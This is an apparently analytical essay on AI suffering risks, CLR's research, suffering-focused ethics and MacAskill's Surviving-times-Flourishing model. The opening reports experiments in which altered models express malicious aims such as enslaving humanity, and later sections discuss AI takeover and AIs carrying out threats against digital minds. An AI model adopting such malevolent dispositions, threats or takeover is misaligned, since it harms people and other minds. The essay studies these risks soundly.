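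A chatbot that says AI should enslave humanity is very different from a superintelligence that tortures digital minds. The altered models are inconsistent, and they misbehave mostly by writing unpleasant things. Wanting power over people is also not the same as wanting them to suffer. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask for tests with more realistic tasks and training methods. Still, the experiments are some evidence that an AI could become malicious without anyone intending it.

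Spite, a willingness to accept a loss to make others worse off, is probably more relevant to suffering risks than a taste for dictatorship. If Alice were spiteful, she would enjoy pressing the button, and Bob would have more reason to believe her. The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether models become spiteful when they train on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. An AI that had played only such games would never have needed to distinguish between helping itself and hurting its opponent. The centre had not published this work as of its 2025 annual review.

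### Near misses

People who study suffering risks argue that a nearly successful attempt to give AI human values, which they call a near miss, could lead to more suffering than a complete failure. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no interest in people except as obstacles, tools or raw material. An AI with almost the right values might fill space with human-like minds, because people value such minds, but badly misjudge what those minds need. For example, it might have learned that people want to stay alive but not that some would rather die than live in constant pain, so it would keep them alive.

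Threats to cause suffering would also work better against an AI with nearly human values. Nobody would torture digital minds to extort an AI that cared only about paperclips, because threatening its paperclips would work better. A compassionate AI that handled threats badly might therefore expose digital minds to a danger that an indifferent AI would not.

These arguments show only what could go wrong. To estimate the risk, we would need to know which human values an AI is likely to miss, and nobody knows that. The wish to avoid agony is among the strongest and most widespread human values, so an AI that learned from human judgments should learn it more easily than most others. An AI that had learned nearly all our values might also let us correct the ones it missed.

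A mistake about whose suffering matters seems more plausible. Most people eat meat from factory farms, and an AI that copied their attitudes might care about human pain but not about the pain of digital minds. This may not count as a near miss, since the AI would have copied those attitudes quite faithfully.

Developers could reduce the danger by making AI systems easy to correct, by testing how they treat beings unlike humans, and by giving them surrogate goals before they start to bargain. Leaving human values out of a system would not necessarily be safer, because it might kill everyone and could still create minds that suffer if they served its goals.

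### The Center on Long-Term Risk's programme

Few organisations work mainly on suffering risks, and the best known, the Center on Long-Term Risk, is small. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a target of $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. The center planned to hire one to three researchers for its experiments on AI personas, turn its ideas about safe Pareto improvements into practical requests to AI companies, and continue its work on "strategic readiness", which means identifying when and how it can safely intervene.

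By mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had decided to focus its persona research on malevolent personas (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). Six of its eight summer fellows were working on personas and one on safe Pareto improvements. The centre said very limited capacity was holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements, and it planned a four-week online course in August to bring in more people.

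The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting. Its April agenda addresses the risk that someone rules them out by mistake. As a precaution, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The center is testing whether current models recommend rash commitments that would rule out these improvements. It expects to find clear failures in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it doesn't know how well the results will apply to later models.

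The centre also worries that its measures could do harm. Teaching AI systems to avoid rash commitments might make them delay commitments that would have prevented a conflict. Some attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. The centre is building a benchmark of how well AI systems can do this kind of research, but it plans to keep it private for now because companies could train their systems to score well on it and so improve their general reasoning.

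The centre has developed methods for judging whether an intervention would reduce suffering risks or make things worse. Much of that research is private. There may be good reasons for this, as there are with research on threats, but donors have to trust much of the work without seeing it.

### How likely are these outcomes?

Daniel argued in his talk that suffering risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, and that anyone who worries about extinction but not suffering should have to explain why. He gave no figures. His main point was that both dangers depend on technologies that people concerned about AI already take seriously.

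This is a good reason not to dismiss suffering risks, but it doesn't show that the two probabilities are close. A misaligned AI could kill everyone even if no machine can ever be conscious. Most scenarios for vast suffering require very powerful AI, conscious machines, and some reason why those machines would suffer in enormous numbers. Unless the last two conditions are nearly certain to hold, they make vast suffering less likely.

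Caviola and Saad have the most relevant numbers, but they were asking a different question, so multiplying their figures together would not give the probability of a suffering risk. Their 65% is the chance that digital minds will exist by 2100. The fifth of participants who expected negative welfare were about ten people, and they were judging only the first ten years. Welfare could also be positive on balance and still include astronomical suffering, or negative on balance with far too little suffering to count as a suffering risk.

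The percentages from the experiments on emergent misalignment don't help estimate the likelihood of vast suffering either, because they measure how often models gave bad answers after researchers had deliberately altered them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give no probability that anyone will carry out threats on a large scale. MacAskill expects people to create terrible things less often than they miss opportunities to create good ones, but this is a judgment to which he attaches no number.

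## How much should suffering count against happiness?

How hard we should try to prevent vast suffering depends both on how likely it is and on how much it counts against the happiness in a good future. Some philosophers give suffering and happiness equal weight, while others think no amount of happiness could make up for one life of torture. "Suffering-focused ethics" covers all views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, though these views differ a good deal in how much priority they give it.

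### From equal weight to absolute priority

Classical utilitarians give suffering and happiness equal weight. The best argument for this starts from the trade-offs people make in their own lives. A runner may think finishing a marathon was well worth the pain. If we counted her pain three times, we would be overruling her judgment about her own life.

Magnus Vinding, who has written a book in defence of suffering-focused ethics, doubts that such trade-offs show much. He argues that when people accept pain for something good, the good thing often matters largely because it relieves or prevents other suffering. He also suspects that evolution has biased us, because a species that thought life wasn't worth the suffering would have left few descendants.

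Equal weight is harder to accept when the suffering and the happiness belong to different people. Imagine a world of one million people with wonderful lives, worth 100 units each. In a second world, one million people endure lifelong torture, at −100 each, and 300 million others have lives barely worth living, at +1 each. The totals are 100 million for the first world and 200 million for the second, so on the equal-weight view the second is better. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the "very repugnant conclusion". Defenders of equal weight can reply that we shouldn't trust our reaction to the example because nobody can picture 300 million lives, but most of us can't picture a lifetime of torture either.

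A modest change is to multiply suffering by a weight above 1. Prioritarians similarly give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Both ideas fit the common judgment that relieving agony is more urgent than making contented people happier. Neither removes the problem Arrhenius described. With a weight of 10, the second world is still better once it has more than 1.1 billion people whose lives are barely worth living.

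MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord point out that some plausible moral views give suffering more weight than happiness and others give it the same weight, but no reasonable view gives it less. Someone who is unsure which view is right and averages across them will therefore give suffering more weight than happiness. For example, someone with 80% confidence that the two count equally and 20% confidence that suffering counts 10 times as much would count suffering 2.8 times as much as happiness. Averaging this way assumes that we can measure value in the same units on both views, which is controversial.

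Other views are about creating lives rather than weighing feelings. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, describes the asymmetry as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones. The corresponding claim about value is that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. The main reason to believe this is that a miserable person has something to complain about, whereas nobody misses out if a happy person is never created.

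The asymmetry is difficult to turn into a full theory, particularly one that deals sensibly with uncertainty. Suppose a couple's child would have a 99% chance of a good life and a 1% chance of a terrible one. If the good life counts for nothing and the terrible one counts against having the child, the couple should stay childless. So should everyone else, since no parent can rule out a terrible life for their child. Anyone who holds the asymmetry has to address such choices, and Thomas proposes principles for reducing them to choices without uncertainty.

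On person-affecting views, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so creating happy lives is not in itself good. These views appeal to people who think morality is about improving people's lives rather than creating more happy people. They remove most, but not all, of the value longtermists see in preventing extinction. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would still kill everyone now alive, so even fairly small reductions in the risk could be very cost-effective.

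Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI give a rough idea of how cost-effective AI safety is if we count only the eight billion people alive today. They assumed that $1 billion would reduce existential risk by one in 100,000 over a century. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that saves an expected 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, about three times the price of saving a life with bednets. If the risk from AI is 5% instead of their cautious 0.1%, the price falls to $250. Both prices are too low if the catastrophe might come late in the century, when many of these people would have died anyway. Still, a person-affecting view need not make AI safety a poor use of money.

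The views that give suffering the most weight hold that no amount of happiness outweighs extreme suffering. In *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan asks his brother whether he would make all of humanity happy if he had to torture one small child to do it. Refusing might only show that we accept a rule against torture, so the example isn't decisive. Anthony DiGiovanni instead defends such views with a principle about outcomes. He argues that a world of immense happiness and no suffering is never worse than a world in which many people experience nothing but terrible suffering, whoever else that world contains. This principle rules out the very repugnant conclusion, which giving suffering a finite weight can't do.

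Defenders of the view that no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering struggle to say where extreme suffering begins. If no happiness can outweigh one kind of torture, it is hard to believe that enough happiness could outweigh very slightly milder torture. Repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that no happiness can outweigh a headache. To avoid that conclusion, defenders have to accept a sharp line between two pains that feel almost the same. On these views, even a tiny risk of one extreme experience could also make a nearly perfect world worse than a mediocre one. DiGiovanni replies that equal-weight views have their own trouble with tiny probabilities, which is true but leaves the problem unsolved for both sides.

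### What the weight does to the example

The earlier example had a 75% chance of a good future worth 100, a 5% chance of a terrible future worth −100 and a 20% chance of extinction, worth 0. If we multiply suffering by a weight w, the expected value is 75 − 5w. The future is better than certain extinction only if w is below 15.

In draft work that allows for uncertainty about which moral view is right, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. With those weights, the future in the example is worth between 25 and 55, so it is still well worth having. But even a weight far too low to make the future bad overall can change what a donor should do. In the table, the donor can spend the same money either on removing a tenth of the extinction risk or on turning a tenth of the terrible futures into good ones.

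| Weight on suffering | Value of the future | Gain from removing a tenth of extinction risk | Gain from turning a tenth of terrible futures into good ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 55 | 1.375 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.625 | 5.5 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The two projects are equally good when suffering has a weight of 2.2. At higher weights, preventing the terrible future is better, even though extinction is four times as likely.

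The limit of 15 also depends on the good future having no suffering. If the good future instead contains 105 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, it is still worth 100 on the equal-weight view, but with a weight of w it is worth 105 − 5w. The example's expected value becomes 78.75 − 8.75w, which reaches zero at a weight of 9, inside MacAskill's range. A little suffering in every good future can therefore matter nearly as much as a small chance of a terrible future.

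MacAskill nevertheless suspects that work to make good futures better generally ranks above work on suffering risks, partly because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of terrible things, and partly because suffering risks are hard to reduce. He says this difficulty has led many people who focus on suffering risks to conclude that they are "clueless".

The example shows how such an argument could succeed even with a high weight on suffering. At a weight of 10, turning a tenth of the terrible futures into good ones is worth 5.5. Making the good future about 7% better is worth the same, because the good future is much more likely. The example leaves open whether anyone knows how to do either. MacAskill says he is "far from certain" about the ranking, and he accepts that suffering risks might be the top priority for someone with different values or more hope of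 reducing them.

### Is a longer future good on balance?

The example assumes that good futures are fifteen times as likely as terrible ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for a hopeful view of the real future in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. DiGiovanni critiqued their paper in 2021. Both sides think that nearly all the value at stake lies in futures where humanity or its successors settle space.

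If we project today's world into space, whether the future looks good or bad can depend on how we weight the welfare of animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model that adds up the welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals. The future came out good when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts for a millionth of a person on the first method and a thousandth on the second. Few people have a firm opinion about which method is right.

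Their main argument is therefore about how what future people, or whoever replaces them, will want compares with the moral preferences we would have after long and careful reflection. Our successors might share those preferences, or care about things to which we are indifferent, but they are very unlikely to want exactly what we most want to avoid. Most people would rather others were happy, though some are sadists, and societies have many laws against hurting people and few that require helping them. If our successors have powerful technology, and some use it to do good while hardly anyone uses it to do harm for its own sake, they should do more good than harm.

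DiGiovanni accepts that future people may reflect more carefully and know more than we do, but he doubts that this will make them give suffering enough weight. Any civilisation that spreads through space will probably favour spreading life, since civilisations that don't favour it will stay small. In reply to a similar worry, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that competition will favour patience rather than selfishness, because patient altruists can gather resources now and do good later. But an agent can be patient without being kind. As DiGiovanni notes, an AI that wanted only paperclips would also plan for the long term.

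I would expect most readers to find the claim about sadism convincing.

 The harder question is about suffering that is only a by-product, as in factory farming.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz count such by-products as the main danger. They accept that digital minds made to work could far outnumber their makers, but they think a little concern could make a large difference. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, since one injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring far more than one meal can increase it. Designers of digital minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance. And if even a few people deliberately filled computers with minds designed for bliss, those minds might produce much more happiness per unit of energy than the working minds produced suffering.

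DiGiovanni points out that people have been wrong about by-products before. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to outpace any new suffering caused by humans would have failed to foresee the growth of factory farming. Digital minds are even stranger to us than chickens are, so people may sympathize with them even less.

He also argues that value is harder to produce than suffering. Many longtermists think a really good future needs a particular mixture of things, such as knowledge, freedom, friendship and happiness, and loses most of its worth if some are missing. Pain can be very bad without any such mixture. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of intense but mindless pleasure, which would be only somewhat good, with a world of intense pain, which would be terrible. If that is right, futures that miss the ideal could contain much that is bad and little that is good. This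 should worry longtermists who hold that view of value, even if they give suffering no extra weight. The argument has much less force for someone who thinks only happiness matters, because mindless bliss would then be as good as any other kind.

### Can survivors correct the mistake?

A common reply to this uncertainty is that humanity should survive first and decide later whether to settle space. If our descendants conclude that settling it would do more harm than good, they can stay on Earth, whereas extinction would remove the choice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this argument is sound but weak, and they illustrate it with invented numbers.

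They suppose that careful reflection is equally likely to lead us to put suffering first or to adopt a more balanced view, and that the future is equally likely to belong to good people, who share our considered values, or to indifferent ones. If suffering comes first, settling space is worth −10 under good people and −100 under indifferent ones. On the balanced view, it is worth 100 and −5 respectively. The average of the four is −3.75. If good people can cancel the project when they find that it would be harmful, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25. The −100 remains because indifferent people wouldn't cancel the project, so the option to stop doesn't prevent the worst outcome.

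DiGiovanni agrees that the option is worth little and adds that it may not last. Once settlers have spread to other stars, they will be hard to call back if people change their minds. If humanity survives, a cruel or indifferent ruler could also lock in a bad future. So the two sides largely agree here, and anyone who argues for preventing extinction on the grounds that our descendants will be wise has to explain why the wise ones would be in charge.

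### If others would settle space anyway

Other beings might settle space if we don't, so the alternative to human survival may not be an empty universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this should make pessimists view human survival more favourably, because aliens or a later species on Earth would probably share fewer of our values.

Suppose human settlement of space would be bad, and let p be the chance that others settle space if we die out. DiGiovanni argues that preventing our extinction is then worthwhile only if their settlement would be more than 1/p times as bad as ours. If p is 25%, it would have to be more than four times as bad. MacAskill's guesses, which put p above 75%, would lower that threshold to about one and a third. DiGiovanni thinks the evidence can't establish that even the lower threshold is met, since we have seen only one species that might settle space. Later civilisations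 would also reach less of the universe, so the true threshold is a little higher. And beings who cared about quite different things might create less suffering as well as less happiness.

The same dispute arises over misaligned AI, where it matters more for what donors do now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even people who put suffering first have reason to prevent an AI takeover, because the AI would probably settle space too and not care about the minds it created. DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. If he is right, people who put suffering first have less reason to work on preventing AI takeover in general, and more reason to work on the particular ways AI could cause suffering.

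Humans might also reduce suffering that already exists elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make what they call wild guesses to estimate whether this could outweigh the suffering humans would add. They give a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about, and assume that a quarter of altruistic effort would then go into relieving what is bad. They also assume that people will put 40 times as much effort into doing good as into doing harm. On these guesses, about 5% of the total effort goes into relief and 2.5% into harm, so human survival would reduce suffering overall.

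DiGiovanni keeps every other guess but thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1, because many attempts to do good would spread life, and suffering with it. Relief then comes to 4.5% and harm to 10%, which reverses the answer; the two are equal at 21 to 1. Nobody has evidence to distinguish a ratio of 40 to 1 from 10 to 1 for civilisations that don't exist yet, so this calculation can't support a confident conclusion either way.

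Brauner and Grosse-Holz also make the more practical argument that work against pandemics and nuclear war often encourages countries to work together, and that it prevents disasters short of extinction, whose survivors might be crueller and less cooperative. DiGiovanni accepts much of this but asks whether a donor who wants more cooperation should fund it directly. That seems a fair question about where to give, but it doesn't imply that preventing extinction is harmful.

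Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that settling space would probably be bad on views that give strong priority to reducing suffering, at least if the universe is otherwise empty. DiGiovanni concedes that preventing extinction looks good on views that give suffering little or no extra weight and treat happiness as the only good. On views between these, the answer depends on guesses about the distant future. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus argues that we may have little or no idea whether the long-term future is good on balance. Kruus finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

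### Improving futures that will have people in them anyway

Greaves and MacAskill offer a way to avoid part of this dispute. If there will be a large population whatever we do, we can try to improve its members' lives, which seems worthwhile whether or not creating happy lives is good. They think much work on AI is of this kind, since a future run by a misaligned AI or a dictator could be as populous as any other. The argument would hold even if the future were bad on balance, because making it less bad would still be an improvement.

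Whether the argument succeeds depends on why creating happy lives is supposed to have no value. Suppose we must choose between a billion future people with lives worth 50 and a billion different people with lives worth 80. A "wide" person-affecting view matches members of one population with members of the other and compares their welfare, so it favours the second group. A "narrow" view makes no such comparison, because nobody in either group would be better off in the other outcome. Greaves and MacAskill reject narrow views as implausible for this reason. Many people will agree with them, but this is the non-identity problem, and someone who already accepts the narrow view's answer to that problem has no new reason to give it up.

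Other suffering-focused views don't count happiness as a positive good at all. On these views, raising lives from 50 to 80 achieves nothing unless it removes some suffering. Turning a terrible future into a good one still matters, but only because it ends the suffering. Greaves and MacAskill's argument therefore supports preventing terrible futures on a wide range of views, but supports making good futures better on fewer.

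The argument also requires that conscious beings exist after an AI takeover. If a misaligned AI killed everyone and created no conscious minds, the population would not be roughly the same size with or without the takeover, and preventing it would be valuable for the same reasons as preventing any other extinction. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI doesn't separate these cases, so someone who sees no value in creating happy lives can't use the whole figure.

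### Would it be better to end humanity?

Critics of suffering-focused ethics often object that it recommends destroying the world. If no happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, and any long future will contain some, an empty world seems better than ours. In the example, an empty world also comes out better at any weight above 15. Most people find this conclusion so appalling that they reject any view that leads to it.

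Defenders of these views reject the recommendation too. Lukas Gloor and Vinding stress cooperation with people who have other values, most of whom want humanity to survive and flourish. DiGiovanni adds that violence would disgrace the cause of reducing suffering, and that an attempt to end humanity could easily cause a catastrophe that left survivors in a worse world. These are strong reasons against ever acting on the conclusion, but they don't fully answer the objection, because a critic can imagine a painless method that is certain to work and that nobody would ever discover.

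Moral uncertainty gives a further reason for restraint. Someone who puts suffering first might be wrong, and so should hesitate before doing something irreversible that nearly every other moral view condemns. DiGiovanni accepts this but points out that someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight might also be wrong, and should then be somewhat less keen on preventing extinction. The stakes on the total view grow with the population, but they grow just as fast on a view that adds up suffering, so this growth doesn't show that the total view must prevail.

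The philosopher Simon Knutsson argues that classical utilitarians face a parallel problem. If someone could painlessly kill all eight billion of us and replace us with a larger number of happier beings, total happiness would rise, so a classical utilitarian would have to approve. David Pearce, who thinks suffering should come first, similarly mentions doomsday devices alongside "utilitronium shockwaves". Utilitronium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and a shockwave of it would destroy civilisation by converting everything into utilitronium. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Pearce as saying that he doesn't find it fruitful to contemplate either. He adds that only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals.

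One can also reach this conclusion without weighting suffering more heavily than happiness. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that someone who accepts the longtermist's account of value, but gives extra weight to the worst possible outcomes when choosing under risk, should sometimes favour earlier extinction.

Knutsson's parallel is a good reply to a classical utilitarian who thinks the objection defeats only the opposing view, but it won't reassure someone who finds both conclusions monstrous. That person can still hold that extreme suffering is worse than any happiness is good, as long as they also think that people have rights and that killing them would be wrong even if it led to a better outcome.

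## Should work on AI aim at survival or at a better future?

People who think advanced AI could determine the long-run future can work to prevent extinction and AI takeover, or to improve the future that follows if we avoid both. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as preventing these catastrophes.

### Surviving times Flourishing

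His argument uses a simple model that he developed with the economist Philip Trammell, in which the expected value of the future is roughly Surviving multiplied by Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that we get through this century without being locked into a future of nearly zero value. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we avoid that lock-in, as a percentage of the value of a "best feasible" future, one where things go exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of the possibilities.

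In MacAskill's main example, Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to his own view. This makes the future worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to our survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every future in which we survive as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival, because 80% of 12.5% is also 10%.

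Other starting points give very different ratios.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from solving survival (points) | Gain from solving flourishing (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |

Flourishing is a larger problem than Surviving whenever the expected value of the future if we survive, as a percentage of the best possible, is lower than our percentage chance of surviving. Someone who gives us a 20% chance of surviving, but expects a future half as good as the best possible one if we do, should think survival is the larger problem by a factor of four.

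The ratio compares the sizes of the two problems but doesn't measure the cost of reducing them. Because the model multiplies the two factors, raising either by a tenth of its present level raises the value of the future by a tenth. For example, going from 80% to 88% on Surviving is worth as much as going from 10% to 11% on Flourishing. Flourishing has far more room to improve, but a donor who can pay for only a small improvement needs to know which step is cheaper.

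### What the average hides

Flourishing is the average value of the future if we survive, and that average includes terrible futures. Suppose that, if we survive, there is a 90% chance of an ordinary future worth 15% of the best feasible one, and a 10% chance of a terrible future worth −35%. The average is 13.5 − 3.5 = 10%. We could increase it to 12.5% by raising the value of the ordinary future to nearly 18%, or by raising that of the terrible one to −10%. These improvements are equally good in the model, but they need different work. Improving the ordinary future might mean persuading people to use distant galaxies well, while improving the terrible one might mean stopping AI systems from carrying out threats.

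The average also depends on how much weight we give to suffering. If the whole −35% is suffering and we give it a weight of 4, the low end of MacAskill's range, Flourishing falls to −0.5% and not surviving would be slightly better. The model assumes that Flourishing is positive, so it is no use to anyone who doubts that.

MacAskill's series contains little about futures that are worse than nothing. The Effective Altruism Forum featured the series for a week in April 2026, introduced in *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026). In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, said they had left out futures worse than nothing to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely.

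MacAskill accepts that the division between Surviving and Flourishing is unintuitive when applied to AI, but he couldn't find a better one. A future counts as a failure to survive if its value is "nearly zero", meaning within 0.1 percentage points of zero. That would include a future in which an AI took over and filled space with worthless machinery, but not one in which an AI killed everyone and built a civilisation worth 1% of the best feasible future. Keeping AI from taking over is therefore mostly work on Surviving, while ensuring that any AI that did take over had decent values is work on Flourishing.

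### Which worlds get saved?

In a 2018 essay, *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell questioned the assumption that preventing a catastrophe gives us an average future. A world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways, so its future may be worse than average.

*Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with Flourishing at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with Flourishing at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, Flourishing is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, the chance that our world is badly run rises from 50% to 95%, because 38 out of every 40 catastrophes would happen in badly run worlds. The future we saved is therefore worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Removing the entire risk would gain 0.38 percentage points instead of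 2.

MacAskill also gives an opposing argument. If computers can do much more with the same processing power than we now think, AI will improve faster and be more dangerous, but a civilisation that survives will also be able to do more good. He considers this the weaker argument, which seems right if AI is dangerous mainly because companies are careless and governments are hostile to one another. But if the main danger is that any society would find superintelligence hard to control, a world that narrowly avoids disaster needn't be badly run.

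### Why the target might be narrow

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which everyone is rich and free, with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people at any time, no war, and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. The paper argues that even this future, which sounds much more than 10% as good as the best feasible one, could fall far short of it, because a single unnoticed mistake could lose most of the value.

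People might settle one solar system when they could have filled galaxies with happy lives. Often, avoiding one mistake means risking the opposite one. People might deny rights to digital minds, who could be most of the population, but if they give digital minds full voting rights, they could soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Similarly, a society devoted to friendship and achievement would waste most of its resources if only pleasure matters, as would a society of blissful machines if friendship and achievement matter too.

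Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, so that a very low score on one makes the whole product low. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of five random scores between 0 and 1. The average value is 0.5^5, or about 0.03, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48, so an average future is worth about 7% of an exceptionally good one.

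This result depends heavily on multiplying independent scores. If the value were the average of the five scores, an average future would be worth more than half as much as an exceptionally good one. If we multiplied the scores but they always rose and fell together, because wise societies tend to get most things right, an average future would be worth about 17% as much. Nobody has evidence about which version is closest to the truth. I think the historical record supports a narrow target better than the toy model does. Most societies since the invention of farming have practised slavery, subjugated women or done something comparable, often without seeing anything wrong with it.

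### Which theories of value make it narrow?

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory of value "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. The total view is fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the feasible value. Filling the other galaxies with happy people might not be enough either. Some uses of matter and energy probably produce far more welfare than others, and people would have to find one of the best and adopt it almost everywhere.

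Value might instead have an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra happy lives add almost nothing. Such a theory is often still demanding. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's share is too small for the limit to affect our choices, and doubling our contribution would still roughly double the difference we make, as it would on the total view.

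If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how we combine good and bad. We could limit each separately and then add the results. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets us halfway to the limit on good, and an equal amount of misery gets us halfway to the limit on bad. A civilisation with 10^22 stars, all happy except one, would then lose about half its value because of that one star. We could instead subtract the bad from the good and then apply the limit. This theory is easygoing, because enough happiness makes up for some misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible, partly because in a huge civilisation a tiny change in the balance between good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

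They consider only theories that can rank any two prospects and put numbers on the differences, which they admit is a substantial assumption. Someone who thinks many futures are incomparable can't use the 10% figure.

Averaging across theories doesn't settle the matter. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person gives equal credence to three theories, one on which value has no upper limit and two on which it does. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future counts equally under all three, common-sense utopia comes out at 53% of the best feasible value. But this method has a strange consequence. In the 1920s astronomers realised that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would then have had to give the unlimited theory less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions about outcomes of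 a fixed size. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give the unlimited theory more influence, though they concede that which options are best depends on which plausible method is used.

Critics are therefore largely right that the 10% figure depends on a scale of value without a low upper limit. To replace it, they would need a theory that has such a limit and avoids the problems above.

A gamble offers a quicker test of whether you share MacAskill's scale. If Flourishing is 10%, an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than certain survival with whatever future follows. Many people would call that fanatical. In the forum discussion, Moorhouse replied to a similar worry that the option with the highest expected value need not be the right one to choose. That is a good reason not to take the gamble, but it doesn't defend the 10% figure, because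 anyone who thinks the gamble is a *worse prospect* than certain survival must put Flourishing above 11%.

### Would people reach it anyway?

A narrow target may not be hard to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether future people would agree on what the best futures are like and would try to bring them about.

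Most people now agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but they can still disagree about what ultimately matters, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. More reflection might also drive people apart, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions get further apart as they walk.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and what kind of mind produces them most efficiently, and the psychology that human beings have in common is little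 help with that.

Great wealth might make people more generous, since someone who owned a galaxy would have little left to buy. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. This low share is only weak evidence that wealth doesn't make people generous, because billionaires reinvest most of their income, and their giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend.

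If only some people care about reaching the best future, trade could still achieve much of it. For example, most people might want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small group of total utilitarians wants to fill the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible. Both groups could get nearly everything they want, because the majority doesn't much mind what happens in other galaxies. Two groups that both want the whole universe, for different purposes, have much less to offer each other. Threats could also destroy the gains from trade. And if a few people hold all the power, perhaps none of them will have the right values.

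Moorhouse and MacAskill still think trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put Flourishing below 1%. Arguments like these raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5% to 10%. With Surviving at 80%, raising Flourishing from 1% to 10% means that the problem of not flourishing goes from 396 times as large as the problem of not surviving to 36 times as large. Changing one's mind about philosophy can therefore affect this comparison more than any new fact about AI.

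### Can anyone improve it?

MacAskill thinks that if his case fails, it will probably be because Flourishing is too hard to influence. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI safety research without anyone's permission. But governing space or digital minds usually requires laws, often international ones, and some people will oppose them out of self-interest. Other decisions may come so late that AI systems will do most of the thinking. Advanced AI might also arrive before a new field of research has produced anything useful. MacAskill thinks the work is more promising if we have at least three more years.

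He estimates that Flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as Surviving and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on. He says the last two factors roughly cancel out. Taken literally, these estimates make work on Flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on Surviving, but he concludes only that the two are at least comparable in value. The numbers are too rough to support the stronger conclusion, which is presumably why he doesn't draw it.

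His main reason for hope is the history of AI safety. A decade ago, people who worried about an AI takeover had almost nowhere to work or donate, and now there are dozens of organisations. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether this has made us any safer, which is a fair question because a field can grow without reducing the danger it studies. This history is good evidence that early research can lead to projects worth trying, but much weaker evidence that the projects will work.

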